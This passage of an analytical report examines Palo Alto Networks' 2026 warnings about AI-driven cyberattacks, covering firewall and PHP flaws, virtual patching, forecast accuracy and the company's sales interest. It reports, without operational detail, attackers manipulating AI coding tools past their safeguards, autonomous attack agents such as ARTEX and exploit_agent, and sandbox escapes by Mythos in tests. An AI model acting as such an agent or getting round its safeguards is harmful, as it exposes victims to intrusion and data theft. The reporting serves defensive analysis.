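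The sources agree on these dates except for the CISA listing, which Unit 42's October text puts on 13 May. CISA's own notice is from 29 May, and *Threat Brief*, Piazza's June version of the Unit 42 text, gives the same date. The error matters because a listing on 13 May would mean that attackers were already using the flaw when the company wrote that they were not.

Piazza also wrote on 9 June that Unit 42 had not seen attackers do anything after connecting. In October, the company still used the phrase "limited exploit attempts", which describes May more accurately than the following months.

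The severity rating gave customers little reason to patch this flaw first. Its adjusted score was 4.7, though its unadjusted score was 7.8 all along. According to Rescana, the US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 9.1, or critical, on an older version of the scale. Even by unadjusted score, the flaw ranks 12th of the 23 CVEs in flyingpenguin's table. Douglas McKee of Rapid7 said in CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting Palo Alto Networks defect* (2026) that attackers deliberately pick medium-severity flaws because organizations tend to leave them for later.

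The case also weakens flyingpenguin's dismissal of the batch as the kind of flaws older tools have found for decades. An older tool could perhaps have found this flaw, but ransomware groups still used it to get into companies' networks.

Some customers may have had no patch when the attacks began. Palo Alto Networks needed 17 fixed releases for different versions of PAN-OS, and it revised the release timeline for 11 of them after 13 May, according to its advisory's change log. Several of these releases were probably not out on that date, although the company had written that patches were ready. Customers could change their settings in the meantime. Those with several GlobalProtect systems were supposed to upgrade all of them, because a partial upgrade could stop the systems from recognizing each other's logins.

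### Whether AI played a part

Palo Alto Networks told CyberScoop that it had found CVE-2026-0257 internally using frontier AI tools. In its advisory, the company thanks only "our internal security research teams". Those teams could have used the AI tools, but no public information shows how much the tools contributed to the discovery.

None of Rapid7, Arctic Wolf, CISA and Unit 42 reported that the attackers used AI. They still may have, because investigators can detect an exploit without knowing how it was written. But the attackers didn't need AI. Jake Knott, a researcher at the security company watchTowr, told CyberScoop that the exploit stood out for its simplicity. The four days between the advisory and the first attack are therefore weak evidence that AI has made attackers faster.

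The case is better evidence for the patching dilemma. If the scan had not found the flaw, ransomware groups might not have learned of it for years, or one of them might have found it first and used it before any patch existed, as attackers had just done with another flaw in the same firewalls.

### CVE-2026-0300: attacks before disclosure

Palo Alto Networks disclosed CVE-2026-0300, the flaw in the firewalls' login portal, on 5 May, but attackers had been trying to exploit it since 9 April. CISA listed the flaw on 6 May and gave federal agencies until 9 May to protect their firewalls. Rapid7 (2026) noted in a separate post that patches came out only on 13 May. Agencies therefore had to meet the deadline by other means, and the patches arrived 34 days after the first known attempt. Prompt patching would have protected most customers from the attacks on CVE-2026-0257, but it could not have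 stopped the early attacks on CVE-2026-0300.

flyingpenguin's complaint that the AI scan missed this flaw is only partly fair. The first known attempt came two days after the company's stated start date for testing Mythos, so the scan could have beaten the attackers only by finding the flaw almost immediately, or in the few weeks of earlier access that the company probably had.

After 9 April, though, Palo Alto Networks had another 26 days in which finding the flaw would have cut the attacks short. The company has not published when the scan reached the login portal. The models may have missed the flaw when they read that code, or they may not have read it yet. They may also have flagged the flaw among findings that nobody had checked yet, which would be a failure of staffing rather than of AI.

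The critic has a better case about the wording of the 13 May post. The company's statement that nobody was exploiting the batch was accurate because the company did not count CVE-2026-0300 as part of it. But a customer reassured by the statement might not have realized that the most urgent patch released that day was for a flaw it excluded.

### The PHP emergency in October

The PHP2Shell flaws posed the same problem on a much larger scale, because an estimated 70% of websites use PHP. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October.

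Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could patch. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Sophos reported that exploit code for the flaws also became public.

The feared mass attacks did not come in the first days. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found that by 26 October attackers had successfully exploited decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The early alarm may have helped by getting owners to patch or restrict their sites. The need to adapt the exploit to each target may also have helped.

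Later findings showed that attackers had broken into Palo Alto Networks firewalls only two or three days after PHP's fix, before those first reports of calm. The PHP patch had in effect revealed a flaw that firewall customers could not yet repair.

### Virtual patching

Palo Alto Networks' answer to slow patching is virtual patching, which blocks an attack in the network before it reaches the vulnerable software. A firewall inspects the traffic and drops anything that matches a rule describing attempts to exploit a particular flaw. The flaw remains, but nobody has to change or restart the software, which makes the method attractive for hospital equipment and factory controllers.

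Fortinet, Broadcom and other companies have sold virtual patching for years, according to Futurum Group's *Can Frontier Virtual Patching Close the AI Exposure Gap?*. They usually write a rule once a flaw is public. Palo Alto Networks' new version, announced in August, is supposed to start earlier, while flaws are still secret, according to Fierce Network's *Palo Alto*. The company learns of these flaws from NOVA and from other organizations that report them to it in advance. Zou wrote that protection can reach customers within hours.

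In Zou's data, most of the 85 NOVA findings that matched public records became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. By this rough measure, customers could have had protection against those flaws weeks before attackers could read about them.

Palo Alto Networks' *Harnessing AI for Prevention* (2026) says that organizations take 55 days on average to install an ordinary patch, while AI lets attackers find a flaw and build an exploit in "under 24 hours". This compares an average for defenders with a fast case for attackers.

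Futurum Group reports that 29% of CVEs "reach weaponization" within 24 hours of disclosure. That percentage probably covers only flaws that attackers went on to exploit, because attackers are known to exploit only a tiny fraction of all CVEs.

CVE-2026-0257 nevertheless shows why 55 days is too long. A customer who took that long would have patched on 7 July, after the first attacks, the larger wave that began on 30 May and the ransomware cases in June. Patching then might not have kept the attackers out, because those in Arctic Wolf's cases installed other ways back into the network.

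Zou claimed that virtual patching reduces the 55 days to nearly zero. That can be true only for flaws the company already knows about, so it would not have stopped the first attacks on CVE-2026-0300 unless someone had reported that flaw beforehand. Aviatrix, a security vendor with its own products to sell, points out that the malicious traffic also has to pass through the device that enforces the rule. Traffic from an intruder already inside the network may never do so. Rules that are too broad also block legitimate traffic, which in a factory could include a command to a machine.

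The method is also less dependable when the flaw is in the firewall itself. The company's existing rules did block attacks on CVE-2026-0262, another of the May flaws, according to flyingpenguin's table. For CVE-2026-0257, Unit 42 recommended patches and changes to settings, and offered tools that recognize known attacker addresses or detect intruders, but it did not list a rule that blocks the exploit.

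Protecting customers before a patch exists brings back the original dilemma, because a rule describes the attack it blocks, and anyone who could read it would learn about a flaw that nobody can fix yet. The company calls its early rules "vaulted", which suggests that it hides their contents, but Zou did not explain how. The rules also protect only customers who buy the service, so everyone else who uses the vulnerable software has to wait for the patch.

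## The forecast of when attackers would have these abilities

Palo Alto Networks expected that by about mid-October 2026, attackers would have AI models like the ones it had tested. Capable models spread roughly that fast, and by the fall several groups of criminals and spies were using AI agents in real intrusions. The company also predicted that AI-driven exploits would start to become "the new norm" in the same period, but there is little public evidence that this happened.

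### From months to dates

The company made its forecast three times in less than four weeks, and it predicted a slightly different event each time.

| Date | Forecast | Period it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Models with deep security skills will be commonplace within six months | by 17 October |
| 7 May | Attackers will gain access sooner than six months after Mythos's launch | before 7 October |
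| 13 May | AI-driven exploits will start to become the new norm in three to five months | 13 August to 13 October |

On 7 May Palo Alto Networks wrote that its original timeline had "accelerated significantly", but the dates changed less than that suggests. The original forecast was "within six months", which already included August. Counted from the launch of Mythos on 7 April, the six months end on 7 October. The new range ran from 13 August to 13 October, so it began about eight weeks before the old deadline and ended six days after it. If the six months are counted from the April guide instead, the new range ended four days before the deadline.

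The forecast did become bolder in another way. In April Palo Alto Networks predicted only that capable models would be commonplace. For AI-driven exploits to become normal, attackers also have to obtain those models, learn to use them and give up methods that already work. That should take longer, yet the company expected this shift to begin by about the same date. In its May posts, it did not mention that it had changed the predicted event or explain why the timeline had shortened.

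Others have reported the original forecast differently. In August Kapko wrote that Unit 42 had estimated in April that attackers would have these capabilities within a year, or by April 2027. The "early waves" of attacks that Sam Rubin described in August came more than seven months before that date, but within the window in the published forecast. One critic gave the forecast as "six to eighteen months", which does not match the April guide either.

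### What would confirm each prediction

The forecasts are that capable models will become widely available, that attackers will use them, and that AI-driven exploits will become the norm. A forecaster could be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

To confirm that capable models are widely available, someone would have to show that a model anyone can buy or download does as well as Mythos Preview on the same independent tests. It also matters whether the model has safeguards that block attacks.

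To confirm that attackers use such models, investigators would need logs or other traces from real intrusions that identify the model or show it doing something weaker models could not. Attackers who use older models to run familiar tools faster still harm their victims, but Palo Alto Networks did not describe that threat as new.

Showing that AI-driven exploits are the norm requires knowing what share of all attacks in some period used an exploit that AI had found or written. Individual cases can't establish that share. The company also wrote that such exploits would "start to become" the norm, which is so vague that a single case might satisfy it.

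### How far capable models had spread

The prediction about availability was already partly true when the company repeated it in May. GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, had done as well as an early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network. By December the public could also use GPT-6.2 Astra, which had taken over AISI's hardened network in every run. AISI had switched off safeguards for those runs, but the public version had them on.

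Anthropic still restricts Mythos to vetted users. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the release of a newer version on 10 November. Anthropic says the new version is better at finding vulnerabilities and, in controlled tests, escapes less often from sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain a program. No public evidence shows that attackers have obtained Mythos itself, if that is what the 7 May post meant. But the April guide had predicted similar advances at other American developers, in Chinese models and in open-source ones.

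Downloadable models matter most here, because nobody can recall them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor scored only 33%. Moonshot released the model on 23 October, and according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the weights became public on 4 November. That was 18 days after the latest of Palo Alto Networks' deadlines.

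The remaining 81% suggests that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general ability in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview. If so, developers can't remove most of that skill by filtering the training data. Comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview would require results for both models on the same test, so this score doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good.

Some attackers steal access to commercial models instead. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes break-ins in which criminals used the victims' cloud accounts to run AI models. The fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. Underground shops resell the stolen access. Stolen access spares attackers the cost of a strong model and hides their identity, although the model's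 safeguards normally still apply.

Models with safeguards came out within the predicted time, and a strong downloadable model came out about three weeks late. That is a good result for a forecast made half a year ahead in a fast-moving field.

### AI agents in attacks before the forecast window

Attackers were using AI agents well before Palo Alto Networks made its forecast. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a China-aligned group had manipulated a commercial AI coding tool into bypassing its safeguards and used it for espionage. The threat intelligence company CYFIRMA called the campaign largely autonomous in its assessment, *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025). The AI tried to break into nearly thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and succeeded in several cases.

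The campaign took place in September 2025, about seven months before Mythos launched. AI-run intrusions in the fall of 2026 would therefore prove the forecast right only if they were more common, more skillful or more damaging than in 2025.

More cases followed in the first half of 2026. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* describes the first China-aligned groups that Trend Micro had seen using AI at several stages of an attack. Some of the groups' agents explored victims' networks and collected passwords on their own. On 11 May, two days before Palo Alto Networks revised its forecast, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. This is closer to what Palo Alto Networks had warned about than most known AI-run attacks, which have relied on old flaws and stolen passwords.

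Mandiant, Google's incident response arm, investigated another case that spring. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organization's cloud systems and gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents then planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of other parties' login details in under six hours, fixing technical problems without help.

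Unit 42's staff were still skeptical in July. Andy Piazza saw no meaningful shift in capabilities, and told Unit 42 that AI-enabled campaigns were at an early stage, had not had major impacts, and were less common than media coverage suggested. He told IT Brew that most of the AI attacks his team had seen were not very successful.

### The Chinese-speaking hacker

One of those attacks, which Unit 42 described on 30 July, shows what an attacker could do that spring with an ordinary model. A Chinese-speaking hacker used the messaging app Telegram to give tasks to an agent that ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from 7 May, the day Palo Alto Networks published its warning, and found no human input after the hacker set the task.

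The agent searched for exposed systems and downloaded an exploit someone else had published. When the first product turned out to have few vulnerable users, it picked a more popular one and tried again. None of its attacks worked, because the outdated systems it found either required a login or lacked a setting the exploit needed.

The hacker's manual and automated attacks together targeted more than 460 systems. All of the confirmed harm came from the manual attacks, in which the hacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) noted that Unit 42 had also given three as the total number of successful attacks. Unit 42's text now lists the three thefts and the 11 other systems together, so the lower total was probably a mistake.

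Unit 42 concluded that the campaign confirmed a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". That is generous, since the agent never got in. Unit 42 also wrote that the agent had done hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, but it reported that the agent sampled about 100 addresses and checked the software version on roughly 40. A competent person with a simple script could do this in a day or two at most.

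The hacker had set up coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic but relied on DeepSeek for the attacks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed the hacker was using. Unit 42 thought such controls had probably pushed the hacker toward a more permissive model. If so, safeguards delayed this hacker's access to stronger models, and a downloadable model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro would remove much of that delay.

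Unit 42 learned all this because the agent accidentally made the hacker's entire working folder public. Google also found two of its cases on exposed servers. The public record therefore overrepresents careless attackers, and more skillful groups may be getting better results from AI without anyone noticing.

### August: few malware samples and one serious intrusion

In late August the company published two assessments that seem to contradict each other. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 were found on computers protected by the company's software, which blocked all of them. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, samples for testing defenses, or ordinary malware labeled with the name of an AI product.

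The study is reassuring about the period it covers, but that ended in June 2025 and does not include the months after Mythos. The researchers also collected samples that someone had already connected to AI, so they would have missed malware whose AI origin nobody recognized. The 12 are a mixed group. Seven were versions of one ransomware program that its makers had probably written with AI help, while the most widespread was a fake recipe app.

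A count of malware would also miss many agent attacks. An agent that logs in with a stolen password and uses the victim's own administrative tools may not need any malware.

The next day Unit 42's leaders gave reporters a much gloomier view. Kapko reported that Rubin called AI a "generational shift" and gave the ten-hour ransomware intrusion as his main example. Sherrod DeGrippo, who runs threat intelligence at Unit 42, was more restrained. She said attackers were using AI at every stage of an attack, but "piece by piece by piece", and that fully AI-run attacks were not far off.

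That is a big change from July, when Piazza had seen no meaningful shift. The ten-hour case may explain part of the change, because it harmed a real company. But it is one case, and Rubin's division sells a service against the threat he was introducing to reporters.

In early September, almost four weeks into the period Palo Alto Networks had forecast, Google's view was closer to DeGrippo's. Help Net Security reported that Google's analysts had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, but thought attackers were moving in that direction.

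### ARTEX and the attacks of the fall

The cases became more serious once attackers adopted ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing framework. *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, explains that ARTEX has six specialized agents that turn a person's goal into commands. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one. ARTEX therefore gives attackers a ready-made harness, while Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks had to build theirs for their own searches.

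On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, which matches the start of the company's window. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI statement that the framework lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. DeGrippo had made a similar point in October, when she told reporters that people with a grudge against a former employer now had the tools to act on it, according to News Anyway.

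The known harm is much greater than in the spring. @IT reports that attackers using ARTEX stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from the South Korean financial sector. A compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service also exposed the systems of more than 2,250 downstream customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Microsoft has blamed a Chinese state actor for using AI to break into ConnectWise customers' systems. In a separate campaign against American and European companies, the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first hijacked account to deep access, and their fastest time was 15 minutes.

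ARTEX has also failed in some cases, because the agents lacked the permissions they needed or because security software on the victim's computers stopped them from spreading. In one intrusion, error messages suggested that several agents had been overwriting each other's work. The developer took the project offline in October, but copies remained in circulation. In early November the FBI counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, some of which presumably belong to legitimate testers.

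Unit 42 published several cases of its own that fall. *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) describes one criminal who got around AI safety controls to steal passwords, plan phone fraud and copy databases. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers attackers who broke into organizations in those fields with agents from Cairn, another open-source framework. On 24 November Dekel and Fakterman described several more campaigns, in which agents used standard tools to automate intrusions across different kinds of systems.

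The Cairn agents broke into their targets, unlike the agent in the July report. The prediction that attackers would use AI agents effectively has therefore held up well, but there is less evidence for the prediction that they would use models like Mythos. Unit 42 lists DeepSeek among the subjects of both the October report and the one on Cairn, and the investigators of the ten-hour intrusion did not name the frontier models involved. Most of these attacks also relied on known weaknesses. Nobody has publicly shown attackers using AI to find and chain large numbers of unknown flaws, the ability that worried Palo Alto Networks most.

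### Exploits without a person

The closest match to the phrase "AI-driven exploits" is in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026. Its main new case is exploit_agent, a system Google's analysts found on an exposed server. The system watched for patches to popular web applications, worked out which flaw each patch fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit. Google wrote that it had never before seen attackers automate the whole process without a human involved.

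The system was probably still small. A Russian-language comment in its settings described it as a "pilot", and the operator seemed to be interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server held data stolen from victims, along with tools for removing other hackers' back doors. It is unclear how much of the data exploit_agent had obtained, because the operator also kept conventional attack tools there.

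exploit_agent attacked flaws that vendors had already patched. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* gives Google's explanation, which is that the patch, the release notes and published research narrow the search considerably, whereas finding a zero-day requires a much broader analysis. This supports Palo Alto Networks' warning that every patch not applied at once becomes a target. It also suggests that attackers can benefit from AI without anything as capable as Mythos.

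### Whether AI-driven exploits became the norm

Google saw its first fully automated case in the same quarter that Palo Alto Networks' forecast period ended. If experienced investigators have seen only one such case, these cases are not yet normal. But it could be the start of a trend, and the forecast came true on the most generous reading of "start to become".

Statistics on exploits give the forecast some indirect support. According to Google, the numbers of disclosed vulnerabilities and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. NTN24 reports that attackers used an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, and then 22 in August, the first month of the company's forecast window. Chance alone would rarely produce twice the monthly average, but zero-days tend to come in clusters because one group may use several in a single campaign. Google's figures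 also do not separate exploits that attackers made with AI from the rest. More people are using AI to search for flaws, and more scanning by defenders would increase disclosures even if attackers had changed nothing.

The number of exploits in circulation is also a poor guide. After PHP's developers released emergency patches in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. AI-written exploits have become common in that limited sense, but these only wasted the time of the security teams that had to check them.

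It is also unclear what the company meant by "the norm." News Anyway reports that in Unit 42's 2025 cases, attackers first got in through a vulnerability 22% of the time and through deception or the misuse of someone's login 65% of the time. If those proportions still hold, most attacks would begin without an exploit even if AI wrote every exploit in use. The forecast makes more sense as a claim about exploits alone, but nobody has published the share of exploits that involve AI. Unit 42 does not appear to have updated its April remark that AI featured in very little of the activity it tracked.

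A looser definition would make the prediction easy to satisfy. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker probably uses AI "in some capacity". That includes asking a chatbot to translate an email. Some of the year's most damaging exploits needed no AI, including the simple one for CVE-2026-0257 that ransomware groups used against Palo Alto Networks' own firewalls.

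Google's forecast for the next stage is later than Palo Alto Networks'. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks three to six months after its November report, between mid-February and mid-May 2027. Like Palo Alto Networks, Google was less cautious when promoting its security products. On the same day, its post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) said that the era of autonomous attacks had already arrived.

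## The advice to defenders and the company's interest in it

On 13 May, Palo Alto Networks listed four steps it said every organization needed to take immediately. Much of the advice is sound and requires no particular product, and government agencies were recommending similar measures that spring. The company's commercial interest is clearest in its demands that security teams detect and respond to attacks within minutes and that they do so on a single platform of the kind it sells.

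### The four steps

Palo Alto Networks warned that AI discovers software flaws at scale, so it first advised organizations to scan all their code with AI models, including the open-source parts, and to patch faster. A software developer can do this directly, but a hotel chain that writes almost no code depends on its suppliers' scans and would mostly just install updates sooner. Scanning also takes expert time, as Tenable's 500 hours showed. If thousands of companies scan the same open-source libraries, maintainers will get even more duplicate reports.

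Faster patching can also break systems. A specialist interviewed for Security Boulevard's *U.S. Officials Consider Three-Day Patch Rule in Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) said that patching in a large organization involves finding the affected systems, testing the update, scheduling an outage and often satisfying a regulator. On Palo Alto Networks' investor call of 18 November 2026, chief executive Nikesh Arora partly blamed recent outages at large companies and governments on patches and configuration changes. He named no cases, and his company sells virtual patching as an alternative, but hurried changes are a plausible cause of outages. Arora expected heavy patching to continue for at least 18 months.

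The next step, reducing what attackers can reach, limits the harm from flaws that nobody has found or patched yet. It can also block the first step of an exploit chain. An organization lists every system reachable from the internet, switches off the ones it no longer needs and restricts access to the rest. For example, restricting access to a firewall's management page made the PHP flaw in PAN-OS far less severe and required no new product. The main drawback is the work of finding out what each forgotten system does, since switching off the wrong one could cut off a supplier or a remote employee.

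Attack protections are meant to stop an intruder who gets in anyway, whether through a chain of flaws or an employee's AI agent. Palo Alto Networks recommended extended detection and response (XDR) on every machine. This software watches computers, networks and cloud services for signs of an attack and can block it. The company also recommended zero trust, which means checking every user and connection instead of trusting whoever is already inside, and segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't freely reach the others. Segmentation can break programs that rely on undocumented connections. Security software has flaws too, as the company's May advisories showed.

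The last step, real-time security operations, is meant to counter the faster attacks described in the warning. Software analyzes data from the whole organization, detects an attack while it is happening and starts responding without waiting for an analyst. This is probably the most expensive step for most organizations, and the most likely to interrupt legitimate work.

Much of this is possible without buying anything from Palo Alto Networks:

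| Step | Measures that need no particular product | What the company sells for it |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix flaws | Faster patching, software inventories | Unit 42's AI-assisted assessments |
| Reduce what attackers can reach | Taking systems off the internet, restricting management pages | Cortex Xpanse |
| Ensure protection against attacks | Limited access rights, segmentation, limits on outgoing connections | Cortex XDR, Prisma AIRS, Koi, Prisma Browser |
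| Run security operations in real time | Agreed rules for when staff may disconnect a system | Cortex XSIAM |

Unit 42's April advice named none of the company's products. It recommended that companies inventory the components in every program so they can quickly tell which of their systems contain a newly discovered flaw. It also told developers to keep the machines that assemble their software off the internet and to store passwords in a secure vault.

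### Minutes to detect and respond

In April Palo Alto Networks wrote that attackers would outpace any organization whose MTTD and MTTR were not in the "low single-digit minutes". In its May posts it asked for single-digit minutes. On 7 May the company justified that target by citing the 25-minute attack, a figure that almost certainly comes from an older laboratory simulation.

Suppose an attacker takes 25 minutes to steal data after first gaining access. A team that detects the intrusion in five minutes and shuts the attacker out in another five has 15 minutes to spare. If each step takes nine minutes, it has seven. A team that takes an hour to detect the intrusion does so 35 minutes after the data was stolen.

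In 78% of Unit 42's 2025 cases, the theft took an hour or more, so a team that needed an hour in total would have been fast enough. For a company that now takes a week, getting down to an hour would cover at least the 28% of thefts that took between an hour and the two-day median. Going from an hour to ten minutes would add at most the remaining 22%. The minutes target may become necessary as attackers automate, but it is a poor first goal for a slow organization.

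An average can also hide a dangerously slow detection. If a team detects 19 intrusions in one minute each and a twentieth in 81 minutes, its MTTD is five minutes, but the last intruder still had plenty of time to steal data. The average also leaves out intrusions that nobody notices.

The April guide called XSIAM, the company's own platform for security teams, the "gold standard" for reaching this target of single-digit minutes. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in June, Arora said that most of XSIAM's 740 customers were responding to threats in under ten minutes. He did not say whether that time was measured from when the attacker got in or from when the software detected the attack, or whether quickly dismissed false alarms counted as responses.

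Unit 42 suggested a different priority in April, when it warned that AI-assisted attackers would outpace defenses that rely on monitoring and response before containment. Barriers already in place, such as the branch protection in the ten-hour ransomware intrusion, do not depend on a fast reaction, and they give a slow team more time. If segmentation slows a 25-minute attack to two hours, a team that needs an hour to respond can still prevent the theft.

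### When automation gets it wrong

People can't investigate every alarm within minutes, so the target effectively requires software that isolates computers, locks accounts and blocks traffic on its own. A wrong decision can disrupt legitimate work as much as an attack would. If the software acts on 200 alarms a day and is right 99% of the time, it makes two mistakes a day, and one of them could shut down a warehouse's ordering system.

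Arora made this point himself in June, when he told investors that frontier models' false positive rates often reach 25% and that one wrong enforcement decision can take down a global production network. He was arguing that AI models need the data and products his company sells, but the danger applies to any automated defense, including XSIAM.

A company can reduce the risk by automating only the responses that are easy to reverse. Software might disconnect a single laptop at once but need a person's approval to disconnect a hospital's patient records. But the most valuable systems would then get the slowest response, so they need the strongest barriers in advance.

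### What public bodies and professional groups advised

Britain's NCSC issued its advice on 1 May, 12 days before the four steps. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a rush of updates and warned that some old technology may no longer be viable. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reported that the agency advised them to start with devices at the edge of the network and work inwards. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* describes the agency's policy as "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems. The exceptions address the risk that updates will break things, which the four steps do not mention.

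CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies on 10 June to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and defer the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: the affected system is exposed to the internet, attackers can fully automate the exploit, the flaw lets them take control, and they are already using it. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

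This ranking is more useful to an overloaded team than Palo Alto Networks' April warning that every patch not applied immediately becomes a target. But CVE-2026-0257 could not have met all of the ranking's four criteria when the company announced it, because nobody was known to be exploiting it, and attackers began doing so four days later.

Even three days may be too ambitious. CyberScoop reported that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fully fix one rose to 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. Matthew Hartman of the technology company Merlin Group told CPO Magazine that many organizations may be unable to meet it in the near term. Federal agencies have until 7 December to comply with the new timelines.

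On 14 April, three days before the company's first guide, the SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released a free briefing with 11 priority actions. More than 60 people contributed and over 250 security chiefs reviewed it, all in one weekend. The advice therefore had broad expert support, but there was no time to test it. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) presents it as a plan that does not focus on any single tool. According to TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits*, one recommendation is a permanent team that continuously searches a company's software with AI. This goes at least as far as Palo Alto Networks' first step, and few small companies could afford it.

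The Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, shared the company's sense of urgency, writing in a joint statement on 22 June that the timeline was months, not years. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) summarizes their conventional advice as strengthening basic security, reducing exposure, and making cyber risk part of an organization's strategy. According to TechRadar, the British government had likewise told business leaders in an open letter that defending against AI-driven attacks took the same measures it recommended against ordinary ones.

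Palo Alto Networks' four steps omit an important subject, recovery. They do not mention backups or restoring systems, even though extortionists often lock their victims' files. A backup that the attacker cannot reach is useful whether the attack took 25 minutes or two weeks. The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, said in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that firms should be able to recover from disruption quickly.

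### What the company was selling

Palo Alto Networks launched a consulting service, Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense, on 17 April, the same day it published its first guide. In *Introducing Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense* (2026), the company offered to find a customer's most dangerous weaknesses, plan improvements and carry them out. Customers also got six months' free use of Cortex XDR, Cortex Xpanse and Koi, three of the products that match the guide's advice. After that they would presumably have to pay for the products, replace them or do without them.

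The 7 May warning doubled as an announcement of a larger program, also called Frontier AI Defense, which combined the service with the company's platforms and partners including Accenture, Deloitte and IBM.

Executives told investors that demand was strong. In June, Arora said that more than 1,200 customers had asked to meet the company and that it had held 800 meetings in six weeks. By September the company had spoken to at least 2,000 companies about its AI defense program, according to Mint's *Cybersecurity infra worth $1 trillion isn't ready for AI* (2026). In November he reported strong demand for virtual patching, which was part of an $83 million deal with a financial institution. He saw an opportunity to sell virtual patching to nearly 70,000 network security customers.

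Investors had earlier feared that AI would replace conventional security software. Arora said in September that the industry had been "guilty and convicted of near death" nine months earlier. In June he told investors that Mythos had increased the industry's "terminal value", meaning what its profits in the distant future are worth today. Mint reported in September that the company's shares had risen 113% since 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. They fell about 30% in October and then recovered, according to International Business Times' *Palo Alto Networks Stock Surges on Record Quarter, Raised Outlook*. The company therefore had reason to convince investors, as well as customers, that AI made its products more necessary.

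The growth figures overstate how much of this demand came from AI. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported that revenue rose 39% in the quarter ending 31 October, partly through acquisitions. In June it had reported 60% growth in annual recurring revenue from its newer security products, or 28% without two large acquisitions. The June figures covered a quarter that ended in April, and only about the last three weeks of that quarter came after the Mythos announcement.

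### The marketing charge and the reply

flyingpenguin argued that the May guide was a sales funnel that matched each recommendation to a company product. This is largely fair, with some exaggeration. The four steps name only Cortex Xpanse, Prisma AIRS and Koi, and XSIAM, which the blog also lists, appears in the April guide instead. But the last step insists on a "platform" without the gaps left by separate products, which describes the company's business strategy almost exactly.

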